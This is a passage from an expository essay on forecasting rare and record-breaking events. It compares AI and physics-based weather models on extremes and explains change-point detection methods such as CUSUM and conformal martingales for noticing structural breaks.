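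Ioannidis and colleagues also objected that the list of 72 epidemics was a biased sample of the most noticed outbreaks, since thousands of others may have killed more than 1,000 people without entering the historical record. Taleb and colleagues replied that EVT studies extremes on purpose, and that α stayed below 1 when they used random subsets of the list. However, subsets of the same list can't show the effect of unrecorded outbreaks. If most of the missing outbreaks were small, the largest pandemics could still follow the same tail, but any new outbreak would be much less likely to become one of them.

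Both sides accept that a forecast should describe a whole distribution, not just a single number. Gelman noted that this is hard to do well, and later evidence supports him. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly state-level cases, made one to four weeks ahead. Coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50% in the growth phases of three large waves, when hospitals most needed warning. According to *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, about two thirds of the models did no better than assuming that case numbers would not change. These forecasts looked only a few weeks ahead and had plenty of recent data, so their poor performance gives little reason to trust estimates of much rarer events.

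### Better judgment of probabilities

Taleb and colleagues also attacked "superforecasting", a research programme led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock that identifies and trains people who are good at estimating probabilities. They called it a masquerade because it scores answers to yes-or-no questions, which don't capture how large an event will be. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied that the programme never set out to estimate tails. American intelligence agencies sponsored its forecasting tournaments to improve analysts' answers to questions that would soon be resolved, such as whether the Assad regime would fall in 2013. The organisers chose questions that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of a yes. Over four years and more than 400 questions, the programme's average squared error was 25% to 70% lower than that of several competitors, including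 a prediction market for analysts with access to classified information.

Tetlock and colleagues think this work is compatible with Taleb's. A skilled forecaster is better at telling real threats from false ones, and policymakers then decide how many false alarms they will tolerate to miss fewer real threats. In their illustration, an ordinary forecaster who catches 84% of real threats also raises the alarm for 67% of harmless cases, compared with 50% for a superforecaster who catches the same share of real threats.

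The benefit gets smaller as policymakers become more cautious. To catch 99% of real threats, the superforecaster would raise the alarm for 90% of harmless cases and the ordinary forecaster for 96%. If only one case in 1,000 is a real threat, a superforecaster who catches 84% of real threats will raise about 600 false alarms for each one caught. Accuracy that works well on questions with even odds could therefore be of little use when threats are this rare.

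Tetlock and colleagues concede that their methods will probably help less as events become rarer, and that nobody had tested how well their forecasters could handle tail risks. Finding out who is calibrated about such events might take centuries. But they think Taleb also needs probabilities, to decide which imagined catastrophes are too improbable to act on. They argue that if every imaginable catastrophe justified precaution, a sufficiently frightening story would be enough to block any technology, including genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator.

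### What protection costs

The main dispute is whether limiting exposure avoids the need to estimate probabilities, since protection costs money and someone has to decide how much to buy. Suppose the bank buys insurance against the part of any daily loss above 50 million dollars. The policy would pay out an average of about 140,000 dollars a year if the tail's shape parameter is 0.1, 1.2 million if it is 0.25, and 4.8 million if it is 0.4. The bank has protected itself without estimating the tail, but the insurer must estimate it to set a premium. If the insurer charges 5 million a year, that could be a fair price or about 35 times the expected payout, and the bank can't determine which from its own data.

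The bank might still choose to buy the policy without settling on a shape if a loss of 259 million would bankrupt it and the premium of 5 million a year is a small part of its profits. Taleb's approach works best in cases like this, where protection is cheap compared with the possible loss.

Suppose a pandemic would cost 10 trillion dollars. If screening travellers for 1 billion would prevent it, screening is worthwhile whenever the chance of a pandemic exceeds 0.01%, a threshold so low that few people would need a careful forecast to decide. A shutdown that costs 1 trillion and works equally well is worthwhile only if the chance exceeds 10%. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent president would have done in late 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. The new estimate would not change the decision on screening, but it could change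 the decision on an equally effective measure that costs 500 billion, which breaks even at 5%.

Taleb and colleagues had compared precaution to buying fire insurance before there is evidence of a fire. Ioannidis and colleagues, who raise the problem of cost most directly, answer that fire insurance makes sense only at a reasonable price, and that a long, strict lockdown may be like paying more for the policy than the house is worth. They also ask which worst case to prepare for, since there is always a worse but less likely one.

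Taleb and colleagues praise the Netherlands for building dykes to withstand extreme water levels, including levels higher than any on record, which engineers estimate with extreme value theory (EVT). According to Ioannidis and colleagues, the Dutch aim to protect densely populated areas from floods that occur once in 10,000 years, and a rarer flood could still overwhelm the defences. That target is a probability, so engineers need an estimate of the tail to decide how high to build the dykes.

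Taleb and colleagues reply that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails when survival is at stake. Someone who keeps playing Russian roulette will eventually die, however large the prize for each round. This is a good reason to give ruin special weight, but a society that can't afford every precaution must still choose among them. Taleb and colleagues narrow the choice by restricting their argument to contagious risks and others that multiply in a similar way, but a government still has to judge which of these are likely enough to justify expensive measures.

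Evidence on what tail protection costs over the long run would help show the limits of the approach. Tetlock and colleagues challenge Taleb and his co-authors to be as open about the results of their hedging strategies as the tournament organisers were about forecasts. Taleb is affiliated with Universa Investments, a firm that sells this kind of protection.

### Dragon kings

Protection would be much cheaper if people needed it only when a disaster was approaching, and the physicist Didier Sornette thinks this is sometimes possible. His paper *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009) uses the term "dragon-king" for an extreme event that does not fit the pattern of the smaller ones because a different mechanism produced it. He reports examples in six kinds of data, including city sizes, epileptic seizures, earthquakes and financial losses.

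*Prediction* (2010) presents the idea as a direct challenge to Taleb's. If a great earthquake is just a small one that happened to keep growing, nothing about its beginning can distinguish it, but if a separate mechanism drives the largest events, that mechanism may leave signs beforehand. Sornette connects dragon kings with tipping points, where a system changes abruptly from one state to another.

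In his financial example, Sornette measures drawdowns, which add up consecutive losses, because a study of single days would miss the dependence between them. Suppose a market falls by 5% or more on one day in 500. If days were independent, three such falls in a row would begin about once in 125 million trading days, or 500,000 years. When runs like this occur in a few decades of data, each fall is probably making the next more likely, for example because falling prices force indebted investors to sell. An EVT model fitted to ordinary drawdowns could then underestimate the largest ones for the same reason that the bank's model missed the rogue trader.

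*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) applies the argument to bubbles, in which rising prices attract buyers who push prices up further. It claims that Sornette's group warned in advance of the 2006 peak in American house prices and of major falls in Chinese shares. The group is reporting its own successes, and a few correct warnings can't establish how reliable the method is. A fair test would have to fix the warning signs in advance and count every alarm, including those not followed by a crash.

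## Modelling the mechanism, and the test of record-breaking weather

Sornette hopes to anticipate crashes by identifying the process that produces them. Many economists and statisticians claim more broadly that a model of the mechanism behind the data can keep working when past correlations fail. Weather forecasting offers a good test of this claim. Physics-based models calculate how the atmosphere will move, and since the early 2020s neural networks fitted to past weather have been competitive with them. Researchers have compared the two on record heat and the strongest storms.

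### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas made the case for modelling mechanisms in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Governments at the time used large statistical models, fitted to past data, to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that the relationships in these models partly reflected how people had adapted to the old policies, so a new policy could change them.

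One of his examples was the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment is 6% whenever inflation is what people expect. Each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers it by half a point, because firms mistake a general rise in prices for higher demand for their own products. For decades inflation varies around 2%, and everyone expects 2%. An economist who fits a line to the data finds that

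unemployment = 7% − 0.5 × inflation.

The line fits well and implies that 6% inflation would lower unemployment to 4%. If the government tries this, unemployment falls to 4% at first. Once people expect 6% inflation, it no longer misleads them, and unemployment returns to 6%. An economist who had modelled expectations would have predicted the return. Lucas therefore wanted economists to model people's aims and constraints, and to work out from these how behaviour would change under a new policy.

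### Causes that hold across settings

It is often unclear which relationships belong to the mechanism. In *Causal Inference by Using Invariant Prediction* (2016), Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen proposed identifying them by comparing data from several settings and looking for inputs whose relation to the outcome is the same in all of them.

Suppose the lender has records from two regions, showing whether each borrower's employer cut their hours and whether a debt collector contacted them. In both regions, 20% of borrowers with reduced hours default and 1% of the others do. Employers cut the hours of 5% of borrowers in the first region and 20% in the second. Collectors contact 80% of defaulters in the first region and 20% in the second. In both regions, they also contact 10% of borrowers who don't default.

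Contact with a collector predicts default, but it is a result of default, not a cause. Among borrowers who had both reduced hours and contact with a collector, 67% defaulted in the first region and 33% in the second. Among all borrowers who had contact with a collector, the rates were 14% and 9%, and among all borrowers they were 2.0% and 4.8%. Only the relation between reduced hours and default is the same in both regions.

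The method tests every combination of inputs in this way and keeps the inputs that appear in every passing combination. Peters and colleagues prove that it keeps only direct causes of the outcome, with a chosen confidence such as 95%. The proof assumes that the differences between settings don't act directly on the outcome. If the settings are too alike, the method may keep no inputs at all.

If a lender based its estimates on reduced hours alone, the 20% and 1% estimates would remain right in a recession in which many more employers cut hours, because the recession would be a covariate shift. A model that also used contact with collectors would give wrong estimates whenever collectors changed their practices.

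### Mechanisms can change too

Knowledge of a mechanism also comes from past data, and a mechanism can change. The lender has checked only two regions. In a third, the government might top up the wages of people on short hours, and far fewer than 20% of them would default. Lucas's example has a similar weakness, because in his account the half-point effect of unexpected inflation depends on how often price rises have turned out to be general. If inflation becomes more volatile, firms learn to respond less to price rises, and the same surprise lowers unemployment by less.

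On the local view of induction, a mechanism is worth relying on if the evidence for it is broader than the record of the outcome. Weather is a favourable case, because physicists and engineers have tested the laws of motion and heat in far more varied conditions than any weather record covers, and those laws stay the same during a heatwave. However, weather models can't calculate everything from these laws. Individual clouds, for example, are too small for a global model's grid, so modellers use approximations partly tuned to past observations.

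### Two ways to forecast the weather

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a leading physics-based system, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). The IFS divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses equations for air, heat and moisture to calculate the next state from the present one. ECMWF has used it to produce a single high-resolution forecast, HRES, and an ensemble of 50 forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. If ten of the 50 predict a record, the forecast probability of a record is 20%.

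An AI weather model is a neural network that learns to predict the state of the atmosphere 6 or 12 hours ahead without using equations of motion. To forecast several days ahead, it repeatedly takes its own output as the next input. Developers usually train these networks on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines observations with an older version of the physics-based IFS. Most AI models also take their starting conditions from a physics-based system.

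Record-breaking weather is too rare to affect average accuracy scores much, so researchers have to test separately how well each kind of model predicts it.

### Storms removed from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, created gray swans, events known to be possible but absent from the data, by deleting storms from the training data. They used FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, and measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. They prepared five training sets from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015:

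- the full record
- the record without any moment when pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) somewhere in the tropics, which removed roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data
- the record without a random quarter of the data, but with all the strong storms
- the record without strong storms in the Western Pacific
- the record without strong storms in the North Atlantic

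They trained five networks on each of the five training sets and tested all 25 on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. The pressure in these storms therefore fell at least 18 hPa lower than anywhere in the tropics in the second training set. For each storm and training set, they ran each of the five networks from 51 starting conditions, which gave 255 forecasts.

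The networks trained without strong storms failed to forecast them. When Hurricane Lee intensified in 2023, almost all forecasts from the networks trained on the full record, and from those trained with a random quarter removed, reached Category 5, although about a day late. In all 255 forecasts from the networks trained without strong storms, Lee weakened at first and then stayed above 980 hPa for five days. Their results for the 20 storms together were similar, with pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulations had become unstable.

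Nothing in these forecasts would have warned a user, because the networks trained without strong storms were about as accurate as the others on ordinary weather, weaker storms and storm tracks. Averaging the five networks would not have helped either, since they all lacked the same examples, although averaging can reduce overconfidence on unfamiliar images. The combined forecast would still have given Lee no chance of reaching Category 5.

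The training data still contained pressures below 988 hPa outside the tropics, but these did not help. Storms at higher latitudes draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released as water vapour condenses. Strong tropical storms in other oceans were much more useful. Networks trained without the strong storms from just one ocean basin still forecast pressures well below 970 hPa for many storms there. On 3 of the 13 test storms in the Western Pacific, networks trained without that basin's strong storms did about as well as those trained on the full record.

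Even the successful networks had not fully learned the mechanism. In a real tropical cyclone, above the layer of air nearest the surface, the inward push from the pressure difference roughly balances the outward effects of the storm's rotation and the Earth's. Within about 200 km of the centre, forecasts from the networks trained on the full record violated this balance about as much as forecasts from the networks trained without strong storms. Sun and colleagues therefore conclude that the latter networks failed mainly because they lacked examples of strong storms, not because they violated the balance. They expect other AI weather models to have the same limitation, but they tested only FourCastNet on tropical cyclones.

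### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested more recent models on naturally occurring records. They compared HRES with three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, and with operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. A temperature counted as a heat record if it exceeded every ERA5 value for the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. Cold and wind records were defined similarly. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records across 244,450 land grid cells. Many of these records came from the same events, since one heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring cells.

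Across all weather in 2020, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES at most lead times, except for Pangu-Weather's temperature forecasts. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage in the first few days. The results for 2018 were similar.

The AI models also predicted too few records. Their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme local value in the training data. They argue that HRES has no such cap because physical principles allow it to extrapolate. HRES had a nearly constant error for cold records of any margin but somewhat underestimated the largest heat and wind records. An earlier version of the paper, *Numerical models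 outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), described HRES's error as nearly constant for heat records too.

Choosing test cases by their outcome can favour a model that predicts extremes too often. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared HRES with operational GraphCast on cases in which both had forecast a record, and HRES still did better. They also found that, for any given share of records caught, HRES produced fewer false alarms than GraphCast.

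### Single forecasts and averages

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue that such studies compare two different kinds of forecast. HRES calculates one possible course of the weather, while single-forecast AI models usually forecast the average of the possible outcomes because developers train them to minimise squared error.

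Suppose the record is 39°C and, given everything known two days ahead, temperatures of 36, 38 and 40°C are equally likely. The best forecast on average is their mean, 38°C. When the temperature reaches 40°C, this forecast is two degrees too low, even though the model has made no mistake. The more a temperature exceeds the old record, the further it lies above the mean, so an error that grows with the margin doesn't by itself show that a model can't extrapolate.

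But averaging doesn't explain why HRES did better. If HRES picked one of the three temperatures at random, its average forecast on the record days would also be 38, but its root-mean-square error would be about 2.6 degrees, compared with 2 for the average forecast. HRES must have had some other advantage. Wessel and colleagues found that on records it was above the average of the physics-based ensemble more than 80% of the time, while a randomly chosen ensemble member would be above that average about half the time. HRES ran on a finer grid than the ensemble, which may be part of the reason. Averaging also matters least in the first few days, when the range of possible outcomes is narrow, but the AI models in the study by Zhang and colleagues lagged furthest behind in those days. Their disadvantage on records was therefore probably partly real.

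### Probabilities of record heat

A fairer comparison is between forecasts that all give probabilities. Zhang and colleagues expected probabilistic AI models to have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same data. Wessel and colleagues tested two such models, WeatherGen (an operational version of GenCast) and WeatherNext2 (also known as FGN), on heat over land in 2022. Their ensembles have 56 and 64 members respectively.

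The study compared them with the 50-member IFS ensemble, both raw and after a statistical correction of the kind weather services use. The correction uses the ensemble's errors in 2018 and 2019 to adjust its average and spread at each place.

The study also measured tail calibration, which is calibration for outcomes above a high threshold, such as the old record. First, outcomes must exceed the threshold as often as the forecasts imply on average. Second, the sizes of those outcomes must match the forecast distribution of values above the threshold, so that, for example, a tenth of them fall in its top tenth. Dividing the number of records observed by the number the forecasts implied tests the first requirement.

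| Forecast | Records above every ensemble member | Records observed ÷ records forecast, three days ahead | Reduction in squared error of record probabilities, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS ensemble, raw | 39–45% | 1.48 | – |
| IFS ensemble, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 0.94–0.96 | 21% |
| WeatherNext2 | 9–17% | 0.97 | 24% |

The ranges in the first column cover lead times from 12 hours to five days. The raw physics-based ensemble completely missed far more records than either AI model, and records happened 48% more often than it predicted. Both AI models predicted close to the right frequency. They also reliably forecast how far temperatures would exceed the record, with a gap of less than two percentage points between the observed and ideal cumulative shares.

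As the heat of 19 July 2022 approached, the IFS ensemble's forecasts for London narrowed around temperatures that were too low. Both 36 and 12 hours ahead, the observed temperature was above the forecasts of all 50 members. The AI models still gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

Correcting the IFS ensemble removed most of its misses. Two years of past errors were enough to show that its forecasts were too cool and their spread too narrow, so its failure does not mean that its equations couldn't produce record heat. But the corrected forecasts implied about 39% more records than occurred. A good model of the mechanism can therefore still give poorly calibrated probabilities, and past frequencies can help to correct them.

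The AI models' lead varied by region. In Australia and the southern hemisphere outside the tropics, WeatherGen's probabilities for record-breaking weather were only 1–2% better than those of the raw IFS ensemble, while WeatherNext2's were 9–12% better.

The size of the AI models' advantage depends on which data define a record. The results in the table use HRES's own starting conditions as the truth, and ECMWF produces these with a newer and finer model than the one behind ERA5. The starting conditions contained 795,818 record cases in 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. Measured against ERA5, the AI models had a much smaller lead, and the raw IFS ensemble gave better record probabilities three days ahead.

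Weather stations provide a more independent check, although both data sets use their observations. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext2's probabilities for record-breaking weather were 10% better than those of the IFS ensemble three days ahead and 19% better twelve hours later. The AI models still missed 50–52% of the station records entirely, while the IFS ensemble missed 62–63%. Even a good forecast for a whole grid cell can miss the local conditions that a station measures, but anyone who needs a warning for one place has to allow for such errors.

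### Better tracks, weaker winds

Tropical cyclones are a harder test because damage depends on both where a storm goes and how strong it becomes. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared probabilistic AI models with the IFS ensemble on 178 storms of at least hurricane strength. The score was based on how much probability each ensemble placed near the storm's actual position. Among the 41 storms from 2025 with enough forecasts to compare, FGN beat the IFS ensemble on about 90% and operational GenCast beat it on 78%.

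Both AI models were less successful at forecasting wind. They tended to underestimate the strongest winds at short and intermediate lead times. Their ensembles also had too little spread, so actual winds fell outside the forecast range too often. The IFS ensemble had a smaller bias in peak winds, but in 2025 it had too much spread, whereas it had too little for heat.

The weak winds may come from the training data. ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of tropical cyclones, and the AI models' winds stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on newer, finer data. Chalumeau and colleagues don't claim to have shown that ERA5 caused the bias. If it did, the models may be reproducing their data accurately, and better data could help more than a better way to extrapolate.

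The AI models did reproduce the relation between wind and pressure. The rank correlation between a storm's peak wind and lowest pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in the reference data. Matching this correlation is a looser requirement than satisfying the balance of forces that FourCastNet violated, because a model can rank storms correctly while making all of them too weak.

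A model that predicts storm tracks well on average may still do poorly on unusual ones. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) assessed Pangu-Weather on storms from 2020 to 2024 and found that it predicted tracks better than physics-based models overall but did poorly on rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. Pangu-Weather issues single forecasts, so this result doesn't show how well a probabilistic model would predict the same storms.

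### Were the records new to the models?

A record set against data up to 2017 is not necessarily outside a model's training data. The studies differ greatly in this respect.

| Test | Training data | Were the events new? | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, no strong storms anywhere | 1979–2015, without tropical pressures below 988 hPa | Yes, throughout the tropics | At least 18 hPa |
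| Sun and colleagues, one basin removed | 1979–2015, with strong storms elsewhere | Only in that basin | At least 18 hPa in that basin |
| Zhang and colleagues, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi | 1979–2017 | Yes, for that place and month | Any, with errors also reported by margin |
| Zhang and colleagues, GraphCast in 2020 | 1979–2019 | Mostly, for that place and month | Any, with errors also reported by margin |
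| Zhang and colleagues, operational GraphCast in 2020 | Further training on 2016–2021 | No | Any, with errors also reported by margin |
| Wessel and colleagues, WeatherGen | Further training on 2016–2021 | Mostly, for that place, month and hour | Any, not reported |
| Wessel and colleagues, WeatherNext2 | Final version trained on data through 2022 | Unclear | Any, not reported |
| Chalumeau and colleagues | Years before the test storms | New storms, but not chosen as records | Not applicable |

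A few extra years of training data make only a modest difference. If yearly maxima were exchangeable, a 2020 value that beat all 39 years from 1979 to 2017 would have a 95% chance (40/42) of also beating 2018 and 2019. A 2022 value that beat the same 39 years would have a 91% chance (40/44) of also beating the four years from 2018 to 2021. These chances are somewhat lower in a warming climate, because the added years are warmer than most of the earlier ones.

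Training on the test year itself is a more serious problem. Operational GraphCast's additional training data included 2020, yet it did worse than HRES on that year's records, so a lack of examples can't fully explain its errors. For WeatherNext2, the overlap could make the results look too good. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) used 2022 to check FGN's design during development, then trained the final model on data through 2022. Wessel and colleagues do not say which version made their 2022 forecasts. Their results for WeatherGen are stronger evidence because its developers make each year's forecasts with a model trained only on earlier years.

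A local record may also be within the range of a global model's training data. A temperature of 40°C was extraordinary in London but is common in Baghdad, and a network uses the same fitted rules in both places. Wessel and colleagues also defined a separate record for each hour of the day, so a mild January night can break a record at a temperature that the same town reaches every summer. Zhang and colleagues used a stricter test, comparing each value with the most extreme one at any of four times of day. Neither study required a minimum margin, so a temperature 0.1°C above the old maximum counts as a record, even though forecasting it may require almost no extrapolation.

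These differences explain much of the apparent conflict between the studies. The results from 2022 are good evidence that a learned model can give reliable probabilities for heat beyond the local record, at least when its training data include similar weather elsewhere. They don't show that it can do so when nothing similar has happened anywhere. The clearest evidence on that comes from Sun and colleagues, whose networks failed without warning, but they used an older model, and no one has run an equivalent test on a modern probabilistic one. It is therefore too strong to claim either that AI models can't forecast records or that they have solved extrapolation.

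### An experiment to settle the matter

The most informative experiment would repeat the storm-removal test with a modern probabilistic model, for heatwaves as well as storms. Researchers would train one version without any heatwave above a chosen strength anywhere in the world, a second without such heatwaves in one region, and a third without a random selection of the same size. They would then compare all three with the IFS ensemble on the strongest heatwaves of later years. Any statistical correction to that ensemble would also have to use data that excludes the heatwaves removed from training. Both Sun and colleagues and Wessel and colleagues recommend similar experiments.

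The researchers would need to report tail calibration separately by margin, such as up to one degree beyond the training data, one to three degrees, and more than three. They should also check the forecasts against weather stations and include ordinary days, so that a model could not do well by always predicting extremes. If the first version stayed calibrated at large margins, it would have learned something that extends beyond its examples. If it failed while the second and third did well, the success of AI models on local records would depend on similar events elsewhere. If the physics-based ensemble also failed at large margins, the mechanism view would lose some of its best evidence.

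Training time is one reason to start with a few versions. The 25 FourCastNet networks took about 700 GPU-days to train, since each needed roughly seven days on four GPUs. FGN combines four networks, and Alet and colleagues report 490 processor-days for each, on faster chips, so three versions of FGN would take nearly 6,000 processor-days.

Real test cases may also be scarce at the largest margins. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) describes a way to create more. The method uses a weather model to calculate how small changes in starting conditions affect the outcome, then adjusts those conditions step by step until an ordinary storm becomes an extreme one. It turned Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, into a storm with a track like that of Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Altering four other hurricanes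 produced similar storms. Before using such storms as a test, researchers would need to reproduce them in an independent physics-based model. Otherwise, a forecaster could fail the test for correctly ruling out a storm that is physically impossible.

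## How soon a structural break can be noticed

A forecaster who can't rule out a structural break may keep using the model and compare its estimates with what happens, hoping to notice a break quickly and then stop or retrain the model. Whether this works depends on how many cases pass before anyone notices the break. Statisticians have known since 1971 roughly how small that number can be.

### Page's cumulative-sum test

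The standard method is the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954. It keeps a running score that rises with evidence of a change and falls with evidence against one. Suppose a medical device harms 1 patient in 1,000, and its operator wants to know if the rate doubles to 2 in 1,000. The test has three steps.

1. After each case, divide the probability of the outcome at the new rate by its probability at the old rate, and take the logarithm. A harm is twice as likely at the new rate, so it counts for ln 2 = 0.693. A case without harm counts for ln(0.998/0.999), or about −0.001.
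2. Add this number to the score. If the score falls below zero, reset it to zero.
3. Raise the alarm when the score reaches a chosen threshold.

Without the reset, years of good results would build up a large negative score, and new harms would have to cancel it before the alarm could sound. With a threshold of 3.33, the alarm sounds after five harms among 140 patients, or six harms among about 830 patients.

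A lower threshold catches a real change sooner but produces more false alarms. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, calls this trade-off the essence of the problem. In 1971, Lorden proposed fixing the average number of cases between false alarms and then finding the test with the shortest worst-case delay.

### Lorden's limit

Lorden showed that when false alarms are very rare, no test can have an average delay much shorter than

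ln(cases between false alarms) ÷ information per case.

The information is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one. It equals the average amount that each case adds to the score after the change, before any reset. For the device, it is 0.002 × 0.693 − 0.998 × 0.001, or about 0.00039. If the operator accepts one false alarm per 100,000 cases, the logarithm is 11.5 and the formula gives a delay of about 30,000 cases, in which about 60 harms occur.

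The formula is accurate only as the time between false alarms grows without limit, and here it greatly overestimates the delay. The CUSUM test with a threshold of 3.33 has about one false alarm per 100,000 cases, and it detects the doubling after about 6,700 cases and 13 harms on average. The delay is this short because the score rises only when a patient is harmed, which at the old rate happens only about 100 times in 100,000 cases, so there are far fewer occasions for a false alarm than there are cases. If the operator accepted only one false alarm per 10 million cases, the delay would rise to about 18,000 cases.

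*Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (Pepelyshev and Polunchenko, 2015) reports that later work proved that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay by Lorden's standard at every false-alarm rate, not only as false alarms become very rare. A related test, Shiryaev–Roberts, adds up the evidence for every possible date of the break instead of using the most likely date. It has the shortest average delay when the break comes after a long period of monitoring with repeated false alarms.

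Large changes in frequent events can be detected much sooner. If the rate of a complication jumps from 10% to 50%, each case carries about 0.51 units of information, and the formula gives a delay of 23 cases. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same formula to a language model that starts to make things up partway through a text. It estimates that measurements on each token (a word or piece of a word) carry about 3.5 units. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the formula gives a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens, but this figure is only a rough guide because the formula is meant for very rare false alarms.

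These results assume that the cases are independent and that the operator knows the distribution both before and after the change. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) points out that in practice people usually don't know what the change will look like. A wrong guess can delay the alarm. If the device's rate of harm rises to 1.4 in 1,000 instead of 2, the score of a test designed for a doubling still falls slightly on average, so the alarm goes off only after unusually many harms occur close together.

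### Betting against exchangeability

Martingale tests don't require the operator to describe the change in advance. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and repeatedly bets that the cases are not exchangeable, at odds that would be fair if they were. If the cases are exchangeable, the gambler's capital is a martingale, which means that its expected next value equals its present value, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. An operator who raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts.

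The bets have to be fair for every exchangeable distribution, since nobody knows which one is true. *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains that no useful bet meets this condition if the gambler sees the full data. So the gambler sees only a rank. Each new case gets a score, such as the model's error, and its rank is the share of cases so far with a lower score. As in conformal prediction, exchangeability makes every rank equally likely if ties are broken at random, and no rank depends on the earlier ones.

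*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple bet. A bet on low ranks multiplies the stake by 1.5 minus the rank, so a rank of 0.1 increases it by 40% and a rank of 0.9 reduces it by 40%. The gambler always bets part of the capital on low ranks and part on high ranks, and holds back the rest. The shares shift towards whichever choice has been winning.

They tested the method on models trained to predict the quality ratings of white wines. In each of 1,000 simulations, the test ran on 1,000 more white wines and then on 1,000 red ones. The delay after the switch depended heavily on the score:

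| Score given to each wine | Needs the true rating? | Median delay, in red wines |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the nearest wine in the training data | No | 29 |
| Error of a neural network, with its sign | Yes | 55 |
| Error of a random forest, with its sign | Yes | 70 |
| Error of a support vector model, with its sign | Yes | 156 |
| Error of a support vector model, without its sign | Yes | 720 |

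With the last score, at least a quarter of the simulations ended without an alarm. The neural network's errors triggered an alarm sooner than those of the other three models tested, and the switch had also reduced the network's accuracy the most.

The gambler tends to lose money while nothing changes. If the capital has fallen to 0.01 by the time of a break, it must grow 10,000-fold to reach 100. Vovk and colleagues avoid this problem with a version of CUSUM that compares the current capital with its lowest past value. The guarantee is weaker because the operator can expect a false alarm eventually, though with a threshold of 10,000 the first one comes after at least 10,000 cases on average.

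Neither version guarantees that a real break will be noticed by any particular time. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) explain in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* that such a guarantee is generally impossible, because a change can be so small that no test could distinguish the new data from the old. A test that doesn't detect a break early may also never detect it. In some of the wine experiments, the capital stopped growing after several hundred red wines because each new bottle was being ranked against a record that now included red wines.

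### Watching inputs and watching outcomes

The fastest monitor in the wine experiment used only the wines' measured properties. An operator can run such a monitor without waiting for true outcomes, but it can't detect a conditional shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, and it may raise an alarm over a harmless change. Vovk and colleagues note that a monitor based on a model's errors would not raise an alarm if the model predicted accurately on new inputs, which is reasonable because the model would not need retraining.

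Monitoring outcomes can detect a conditional shift, but only after target labels arrive. The hypothetical lender would need only a few hundred salaried loans to notice that their default rate had risen from 1% to 4%, but it would keep lending at the old estimate while it waited to see which of them defaulted. Checking only a sample of outcomes adds to the delay. If the device's operator follows up a random 5% of patients, it needs 134,000 patients to collect the 6,700 cases required to detect a doubling, and about 270 of those patients are harmed.

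Several monitors together can help identify the cause of a change. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024), Hindy, Luo and colleagues simulated an aircraft steering along a runway by camera. One monitor tracked the camera images and another tracked the system's estimates of the aircraft's position and heading. A failing camera should change only the images, while a new airport should change both. Each monitor trained a small neural network to predict which of two samples was newer and bet on its predictions. The alarm came after an average of 15 rounds when the researchers added noise to the images and 22 rounds when they introduced a new airport. An older martingale method took 38 and 63 rounds.

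The result of 15 rounds is close to the minimum for this method. A correct guess multiplies the capital by about 1.46, so even a network that is always right needs 13 rounds to reach 100. Neither monitor uses true outcomes, so neither would detect estimates that had become wrong while the images and the estimates kept their usual distributions.

### A study of certified predictions

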